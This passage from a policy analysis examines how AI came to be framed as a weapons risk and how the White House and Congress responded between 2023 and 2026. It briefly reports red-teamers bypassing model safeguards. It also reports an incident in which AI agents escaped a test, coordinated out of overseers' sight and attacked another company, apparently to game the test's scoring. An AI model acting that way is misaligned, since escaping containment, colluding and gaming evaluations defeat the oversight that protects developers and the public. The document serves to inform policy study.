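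Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, because developers need large numbers of them to train frontier models and few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues, one of the teams Hatz discusses, therefore propose nuclear-style controls adapted to chips, but acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Limits on chips also do much less to stop someone who downloads a finished model. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in the review, is more hopeful and argues that countries could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified some nuclear ones if they concentrate on chips and start preparing the methods early.

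Hatz mainly argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, in one account because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. A government proposing limits on AI today could learn from that failure whether or not chips are like uranium. Hatz is persuasive about careful historical research, but politicians who compare AI to the bomb in speeches are usually not doing that kind of research. She also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which probably favoured people who find the analogy useful.

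The policies that a nuclear comparison suggests also depend on which nuclear technology people have in mind. Comparing AI to bombs suggests secrecy, deterrence and efforts to stop other countries catching up, while comparing it to power stations suggests inspections, accident reports and insurance. Some of the works Hatz covers propose requiring AI developers to demonstrate that certain risks are below a set threshold, as nuclear regulators require of power companies. That requirement is much closer to riskification than to an emergency measure, so a person can call AI "nuclear" and still want fairly ordinary safety regulation.

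### Two hard cases

A model that can break into computer systems with little human help does much of the damage itself, so "weapon" is a reasonable description. It isn't helping anyone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, unless someone uses it to steal the designs for one. Whether "mass destruction" fits depends on the target. An attack that cut off a region's electricity for weeks in winter could kill thousands of people, while the theft of a million credit card numbers would kill nobody. Lindsay's definition might cover the attack on the grid. The American criminal statute probably wouldn't, however many people died, because its categories are explosives, poisons, biological agents and radiation.

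Strict weapons controls could also make cyberattacks harder to stop. Network defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, and they can repair them if they get a hacking model first. Giving defenders early access is therefore a sensible policy, whereas giving hospitals samples of sarin would not help protect a city from it.

A model that escapes its developer's control, as AI agents did in some incidents in 2026, is harder to describe as a weapon. A weapon normally has a user who wants to harm someone. An escaped model may have no user, and its developer presumably wanted to keep it contained. Protection against foreign spies doesn't solve this problem, because the danger begins inside the company. A better comparison is a reactor accident or a virus that leaks from a laboratory. Both suggest containment, constant monitoring and a reliable way to shut the system down, or not building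 it until those exist.

An escape is also not necessarily a catastrophe. If a model copied itself to a rented server and did nothing else, its developer would have had a serious safety failure, but nobody would have died. If the model then designed a virus and persuaded someone to make it, officials would be dealing with a biological weapon and would need to find the person and the virus as well as shut down the model.

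## Who made the weapons claim and how the White House responded

The first warnings to Washington that chatbots might help someone make a biological weapon came mostly from the people who built and tested the chatbots. In early 2023, the AI company Anthropic and outside biosecurity specialists began trying to get dangerous answers from its models, a practice known as red-teaming. By the end of October, President Biden had included the same concern in an executive order.

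### Testers, scientists and a Senate hearing

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* describes more than 150 hours of this work over six months. The specialists learned to get around the model's safeguards, using a private version without the monitoring that ordinary users face. They found that leading models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. That is worrying, but a test by experts doesn't measure how much the models would help beginners.

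Rocco Casagrande, who took the test tubes to the office building beside the West Wing, did similar work. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, he said his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had worked with AI developers since February on red-teaming and controlled experiments. He was helping companies look for the danger in the same year he demonstrated it to officials. Some overlap was hard to avoid because few people know both fields, but it probably left officials with few independent experts to consult.

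Scientists and executives made a much larger claim on May 30, 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes their one-sentence statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They didn't say how AI would cause extinction, how soon, or what governments should do about it.

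Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the statement too, but when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that July, he focused on a narrower danger, biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), he said that long-term threats to humanity were abstract and distant, which made them hard to address through policy. He thought it might be best to start with nearer dangers as practice.

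Anthropic had found that existing models could fill in some of the harder steps towards a biological attack, which a person couldn't learn from Google or textbooks, but only "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei warned of a substantial risk that in two to three years models would fill in all the missing pieces unless developers added safeguards. He based this on estimates that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates, as he suggested, gives growth of roughly six to twenty times a year.

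The weak point in the argument is the step from fast growth to "all the missing pieces". A thousandfold increase in training resources doesn't guarantee that a model will solve a particular laboratory problem, and someone who gets nine steps out of ten right still has no weapon. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, in which novices using the model did somewhat better on weapons-related tasks than those without it. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this result doesn't show whether Amodei's forecast, which ran until July 2026, was right.

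The senators couldn't check most of what Amodei told them and had to rely largely on their trust in him. He described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", with good reason, since a fuller account could have served as a guide to the hard parts of a biological attack. He offered private briefings and said that the officials Anthropic had already briefed found the results disquieting. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reports that both Democrats and Republicans expressed alarm. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) put the claim more strongly than his written testimony, which never uses the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". It said he had warned that AI might soon help produce such weapons.

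The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes spoken remarks in which Amodei called the danger "a grave threat to U.S. national security". He compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, and asked Congress to make developers pass safety tests before releasing them. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, should oversee the testing, and he accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. On the checklist, he had claimed mass harm and asked for urgent action, though through ordinary legislation. The senators' alarm was moral support, but no institution had yet authorised anything, so this was still only a securitizing move.

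### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It dealt with fraud, discrimination, jobs and privacy as well as weapons, and it introduced a new category, the dual-use foundation model. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A model also counts if someone could easily modify it to do so. Biden's order gave three examples of such tasks:

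- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, for powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This was sensible, because thieves and determined users may be able to remove them.

Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, those results had to include any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop or obtain biological weapons. The interim rules didn't mention chemical or nuclear weapons. The emphasis on biology resembles Amodei's, but that doesn't prove he influenced the drafting. Jason Matheny,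 head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March 2023.

The order's legal reasoning was rather indirect. It invoked the act "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which describes AI as something the country needs a steady supply of, like steel, although the reporting duty was mainly useful for spotting dangerous models.

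Officials also needed to decide which models to cover before anyone had tested them, so the order used computing power as a substitute for test results. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about twelve days and the biological threshold in less than seventeen minutes.

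Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise this approach in *The LLM Mirage*. They argue that the order was motivated by effects, such as novices making weapons, but triggered by an input, computing power. Small specialised systems can do military work without frontier-scale computing. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They are right that a threshold like this can miss dangerous systems, but they overstate the contrast with task-based assessment. Biden's definition did list dangerous tasks, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace the interim numbers. The lower biological threshold was also an attempt to catch specialised models.

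In the order, Biden invoked a national emergency over cyberattacks, first declared in 2015, to have the Commerce Department propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models that could be useful for hacking. The CBRN provisions did not rely on an emergency. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to study the danger and the Defense Department to commission another study from the National Academies. He also told federal agencies to require recipients of their research funding to buy any synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders.

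By the checklist's standards, President Biden had accepted a claim of mass harm and treated it as urgent, although he applied "the highest urgency" to governing AI in general. The reporting duty was probably still riskification, even though it was based on a defence law. The weapons claim alone didn't lead him to bypass any rules.

### The WMD office and the 2024 memorandum

The Department of Homeland Security gave its AI study to its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, whose officials normally deal with threats such as nerve agents and dirty bombs. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports the study's central concern that AI could increase access to the information needed to design and develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

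FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes the office's proposals, which included standards for "unacceptably dangerous responses" from language models and checks on who was buying high-risk tools and services. The office also proposed keeping some data on what makes pathogens harmful out of public databases, where developers could use it to train AI. Model testers who passed background checks or obtained security clearances could receive training on specific threats. Most of the other proposals were guidance. Restricting data and vetting testers are familiar security practices, though scientists who depend on open databases might reasonably object to them.

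Despite having "weapons of mass destruction" in its name, the office was practising something close to riskification. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led it, didn't sound as if she was preparing for an emergency. She told FedScoop that the companies all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". In an interview for GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, she said AI would lower barriers for everyone, including malign actors, and that her report tried to balance containing risk with encouraging innovation.

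Biden moved further towards the security agencies with his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which divided up the testing of frontier models. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would run voluntary unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models acting on their own, while the NSA and the NNSA would develop classified tests in their own fields. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* confirms that the NNSA would lead on nuclear and radiological risk. These agencies had accepted the weapons claim by taking on routine tasks, as Bigo's work on security professionals would predict.

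Before the memorandum's release, White House official Maher Bitar said it would be "speaking to many audiences at once" and that part of it would remain classified, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS compares the memorandum with NSC-68, the 1950 document that recommended a huge American arms build-up against the Soviet Union, but acknowledges that Biden wasn't proposing one.

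Weapons are only a small part of the memorandum, much of which is about attracting foreign scientists, building data centres and helping the government use AI. Divyansh Kaushik, a consultant on technology and security, told FedScoop that the document took a very broad view of national security. Most of its urgency is about competition, and its strongest warning is that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if it acts too slowly. Biden still depended on developers' cooperation for the weapons tests.

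### What survived the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for less regulation and encouraged developers to release open models. It also warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for these risks, in partnership with their developers.

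| Measure | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Trump rescinded the order that required them |
| Civilian tests for weapons skills | Voluntary, led by the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, led by the same body under a new name |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Agencies were to make it a condition of research funding | The Action Plan recommended such a condition |
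| Exports of AI chips | New worldwide limits in January 2025 | Commerce announced their withdrawal within four months, and the administration later approved some advanced chip sales to China |

The idea that AI could help people make weapons survived, as did measures that relied on cooperation or on the terms of federal grants, but the order that compelled companies to report did not. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that parts of Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the Biden order he had rescinded.

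Gupta and Reddie think rules were removed so easily because Washington never defined AI "weaponization". Without a definition, opponents of a control could remove it without showing that the danger had passed, and the debate shifted towards industrial competitiveness. This explanation fits the chip limits, which the Commerce Department justified withdrawing by citing the burden on American companies and the damage to diplomacy. It fits Executive Order 14110 less well, because Biden's order named a specific harm, non-experts making CBRN weapons, and Trump rescinded it anyway. A precise definition can make a reversal harder to defend, but it can't prevent one when the president objects to the regulation itself.

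### Cyberattacks and escaped agents

By 2026 cyberattacks had become the main concern. Trump's June order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA designate "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities and doesn't mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A cybersecurity order wouldn't need to mention them, but this one also set the government's main new category for advanced AI, and Biden's equivalent had put CBRN weapons first.

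The following month, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Soon after the break-in, Wakefield (2026) wrote in *Frontier Panic* that the aim was simply to steal the answers to the test. METR later found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, and neither account involves a terrorist or a foreign spy.

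The attack gave people who wanted stronger controls a public event that lawmakers could point to, which warnings about biology had lacked. Employees of every major AI laboratory signed an open letter asking for time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that members of both parties proposed bills, particularly after the incident.

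The weapons frame extends fairly easily to the incident if it is treated as a cyberattack, but fits badly if it is treated as an escape, because the failure was inside OpenAI's own testing system, where customer identity checks and DNA screening would have made no difference.

Biden's definition had included both cyberattacks and the evasion of human control since 2023, and Amodei had already proposed tests for whether autonomous systems could escape. In 2026 these dangers became a higher priority in some parts of the government. Trump's June order replaced the weapons frame with cyber risk, but Washington more broadly now uses both. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, for example, still covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons alongside cyber threats.

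Wakefield, a geographer, thinks the whole reaction resembles what she sees as a panic over climate change in the 2010s. She argues that "frontier model" used to mean a leading system, and that around 2023 laboratories and governments turned it into the name of a dangerous object that only specialists could govern. Her history of the term is useful. In July 2023, the month of Amodei's testimony, an influential paper defined frontier AI partly by its possible dangerous capabilities, and four large companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. But a similarity in language doesn't show whether the danger is real. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company is also much stronger evidence of a problem than a speculative scenario.

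### Accepted by agencies, resisted by the president

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging companies to develop AI capabilities more slowly. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to WLRN, Trump responded two days later by asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

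Trump was rejecting only the takeover claim and strong regulation. He hadn't denied that AI could help hackers, and he had signed the June order three months earlier, though that order limited what the government could do. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access to models before release, which the final version cut to 30.

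His question about the executives' motives also shows how a speaker's standing can change. In 2023, senators found Amodei's warning more credible because he ran an AI company, which meant he knew the technology and was criticising his own industry. Trump saw the same role as a reason for suspicion. Executives who ask for rules that would hurt their companies should usually be more believable, unless they expect the rules to hurt their competitors more.

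On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It responds to the same fears that Trump had dismissed two weeks earlier, but it is voluntary and leaves the companies to police themselves.

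The NSA, the NNSA and CAISI have made testing AI for dangerous capabilities part of their work, partly on presidents' orders. Trump has accepted enough of the security claim to let that work continue and to sign an accord, but not enough to support strong regulation, so he and the agencies are not simply on opposite sides. He has been willing to use the language of weapons for other threats, having designated fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction only nine months before. That designation placed little burden on any industry he wanted to promote, whereas binding rules on AI would fall on companies he regards as essential to American leadership.

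## How Congress took up the weapons frame

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to submit their models for testing, although members of both parties had spoken of AI-assisted weapons and proposed many bills. Such a law would be the clearest formal support the weapons claim could receive. In Roe's terms, many members had identified a threat, but Congress had not mobilized against it.

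Members of Congress are hard to study as an audience because they are also speakers. CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, on "the very urgent matter of bioweapons and cyberattacks". He was challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats at the time, so he was partly trying to persuade his own colleagues. In the same video he raised electricity bills, privacy and AI systems that train other AI systems. The remark shows that he accepted the weapons claim, but not that it mattered more to him than the other issues.

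### The first bills, 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a framework for what they called extreme risks. It covered only the risk of AI helping someone carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. A developer would need a licence before releasing a frontier model, and officials would consider only the model's safeguards against those four dangers. They might let the developer publish a low-risk model openly but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. The senators left open whether the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a coordinating body or a new agency should oversee the licensing.

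That December the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill was based on the framework and would have given the job to a new office in the Commerce Department. Its title presented safety reviews as part of a race with other countries, probably to attract colleagues who disliked regulation. The bill expired within weeks, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

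Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, led the Senate subcommittee that heard Amodei's warning about biology in 2023. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, with some of the tests classified. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before deploying them or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight.

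Weapons are only one of the dangers the Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers, along with loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties and the labour market. A year later its sponsors were defending it on different grounds, though the proposed tests had not changed. According to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they asked Senate leaders for a vote in September 2026 because swarms of rogue agents had hacked public websites and systems.

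### Four House bills in 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill grew out of a draft they had released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same general threshold as Biden's order.

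Most of the bill resembles ordinary regulation of a risky industry, with incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. But it also includes an emergency power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or even internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A power to stop a company from using its own model internally is probably an exceptional measure on Floyd's account, even if Congress grants it after a normal debate.

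Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts the penalty for defying an emergency order at up to $20 million a day. But the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model and broke out of an internal test.

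The ATOMIC Act, from Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrat Sara Jacobs, stays closest to the weapons frame. It would have Energy Department laboratories test large developers' models for nuclear dangers before public release. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model giving someone technical help to make a nuclear weapon illegally, and a model revealing restricted data, the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons. The definition also includes loss of control over nuclear weapons or facilities, and scheming behaviour that involves them, so it covers AI as a danger in its own right as well as AI as an assistant. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, described the tests as research and said they were "not putting guardrails" on AI.

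Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act goes further, because the NSA's recommendations would generally bind developers. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. But MeriTalk reports that a developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish its review on time. This clause would keep the NSA from holding up a harmless model indefinitely, but it also means an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline.

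### The Senate talks and the autumn frameworks

Republican senators Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader, spent September negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz described the talks on X as dealing with catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Under the bill, developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

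The legal tools under discussion were much more ordinary than the danger Cruz described. Courts already apply a duty of care to doctors and manufacturers, and a right to sue limits what officials can do in the name of security. The details were unsettled. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Gold had reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By late November, Cruz was saying he hoped for common ground in the next Congress.

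Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed a SAFE AI Act in July. According to Crowell & Moring, it would create a testing and verification process led by NIST and ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Warner's committee oversees spy agencies, but he chose a civilian standards body to lead the tests.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also chose NIST. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out her principles of October 7. NIST would write safety standards covering CBRN threats, cyberattacks, loss of human control, automated self-improvement and agents that escape from tests. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards. The requirement is strong, but it would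 apply continuously and not depend on an emergency, so it is closer to riskification than to securitization.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which circulated on November 17 without a named author, borrows most directly from weapons policy. It would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would face separate safety reviews, and penalties if they knowingly hid serious risks.

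The framework is modeled mainly on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets for laboratories. Both are lasting precautions, so the framework also belongs mostly under riskification, despite the phrase "weapons-grade accountability". The nuclear comparison is a weaker guide to measurement, because an AI model contains no radioactive material to weigh. Examiners would have to test what the model can do, and those tests may miss abilities that a cleverer user would find.

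| Proposal | Listed harms | Responsible agency | Testing duty | Power to block a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King (2024) | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks | Left open in the framework; a new Commerce office in the bill | Evaluation before release | Yes, by refusing a licence under the framework | Expired in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Weapons use by adversaries, loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and others | Energy | Compulsory programme, partly classified | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part | Sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
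| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Catastrophic risk | Commerce | Safety assessments and independent audits | Yes, by emergency order | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Certain catastrophic incidents | Homeland Security | None; developers must be able to shut systems down | Yes, by ordering a shutdown | In a House committee |
| ATOMIC Act (2026) | Nuclear weapons, secrets and facilities | Energy | Laboratory tests before public release | None; Maloy's aide calls it research | Introduced by August |
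| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks (September 2026) | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats | Commerce | Possible tests by government auditors | Yes, subject to challenge in court | No published text in mid-September |
| Cantwell framework (October 2026) | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, self-improvement and escaped agents | NIST | Continuous testing and independent audits | Yes, if a model hasn't passed its audit | Principles for legislation |
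| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats | NSA, under Commerce rules | Review before release | Yes, unless the NSA misses its deadline | Referred to two House committees |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | NIST, national laboratories and other agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | None stated | Framework only |

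Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have made the most drastic proposal in Congress, and it doesn't depend on the weapons frame. They want to ban superintelligence permanently and suspend advanced AI development until a new federal agency can regulate it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that company executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades. Sanders bases his case on jobs, health, humanity's future and, above all, the danger that people will lose control of AI. Although he doesn't rely on the threat of a terrorist or a virus, he follows the grammar of security more closely than Cruz does.

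### Why weapons language suits Congress

House and Senate leaders send each bill to the committees responsible for its subject. A bill about hiring software might go to the committees on labour and the judiciary, but one about weapons gives members who work on defence and intelligence a reason to take part. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee when he co-wrote the 2024 framework, and King and Moran both sat on the Intelligence Committee. Gottheimer sits on the House Intelligence Committee, and his bill went both there and to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

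A narrow focus on catastrophe also helps the Commerce Committee keep control of legislation. The committee oversees the department that houses CAISI, so Cruz could write a bill about testing for biological and nuclear threats without settling what AI does to wages or copyright. Each extra subject would bring in another committee chair who could delay the bill. These advantages probably influenced how members wrote their bills, but they don't prove that anyone chose weapons language for that reason. Reed and King could have taken the danger seriously because they had learned about weapons on their committees.

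Weapons language also makes it easier for Republicans to support limited regulation when they usually oppose regulation. Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around "more consequential threats" without harming America's position in the AI race. He could hardly have said the same about a general licensing system for chatbots. The ATOMIC Act relies on a similar distinction, since Maloy said she wanted to get regulation right and avoid too much of it.

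But members can agree on AI bills without talking about weapons, particularly since the Hugging Face attack. The Kill Switch Act, which concerns the ability to turn a system off, has sponsors from both parties. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that large majorities might also support whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and better security against Chinese theft of models. Outside groups have also shifted toward arguments that don't involve weapons. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking for binding standards and independent testing. They cited escaped agents and whistleblowers, and did not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

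### Why agreement in speech hasn't produced a law

Senators can call bioweapons an urgent danger without deciding who may stop a model's release, but a bill has to specify who holds that power. The proposals above give it to Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or the NSA. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported in early December that there was still no clear consensus on which core ideas would make it into final legislation.

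Members also disagree about whether federal law should override state law, known as pre-emption. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own substantive requirements on AI audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework must override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. ARI and its allies want a federal minimum that states can exceed. In November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act in that direction, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed and she might go ahead without him. People on both sides can accept evidence that AI can help someone make a virus, so such evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

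Committee chairs' interest in jurisdiction helps explain the appeal of a narrow bill and makes a broad one harder to organise. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, proposed a select committee to bring the AI debate together. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Cruz as saying that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming Democratic chairs in the House were lobbying against a similar panel there.

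The leaders who controlled the agenda in 2026 were in no hurry to act. In September House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, warned against smothering American innovation and signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election. Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would veto new rules. His June order also gave members who trusted the administration a reason to wait, because the NSA and CAISI could continue voluntary tests without a new law.

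Trump doesn't oppose every law about AI. On December 3 he signed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Neenan (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* that it requires new data centres to have plans either to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own power sources. Congress could therefore pass a law affecting AI companies, at least when the law helped them build and the president wanted it.

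### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee again, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and Warner may chair the Intelligence Committee. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, is likely to succeed Cruz as its chair. Senators who have already proposed tests for weapons-related dangers could therefore chair three of the most relevant committees.

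The election gave members of Congress a mandate to act on AI, but a much less clear one to act on weapons risks. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined concern about a possible catastrophe with local disputes over data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. People who voted on the basis of noise and higher electricity bills may have no opinion about AI and nerve agents.

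Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. Wiblin thinks that is probably achievable for AI. Overriding a veto is much harder, since it takes 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 representatives. On current figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A bill weak enough to win all those votes might not do much about weapons.

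One way around this is to attach AI provisions to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence authorisation. The House passed its version in July by 216 to 212, but senators blocked debate on the Senate version, and negotiators have been working on a compromise. The bill expires if Congress doesn't pass it before January 3. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The final text was expected within days, and both chambers still had to vote.

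The three chip bills gained support in November from a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. If they pass, Congress will have overruled, on security grounds, part of the president's AI policy, under which the Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. But the bills mainly address worries about China's military and AI companies. They might slow a Chinese laboratory, but they would not require anyone to check whether an American chatbot can help a novice make a virus.

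## Classified testing of frontier models and the cost of secrecy

A realistic test of whether an AI model can help someone design a nuclear weapon has to be partly secret, because US law classifies the correct answers. That reason doesn't apply to most other tests of frontier models. But in 2026 the Trump administration also withheld the rules of a new cybersecurity review and, according to press reports, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on AI models.

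### Nuclear secrets and published biology

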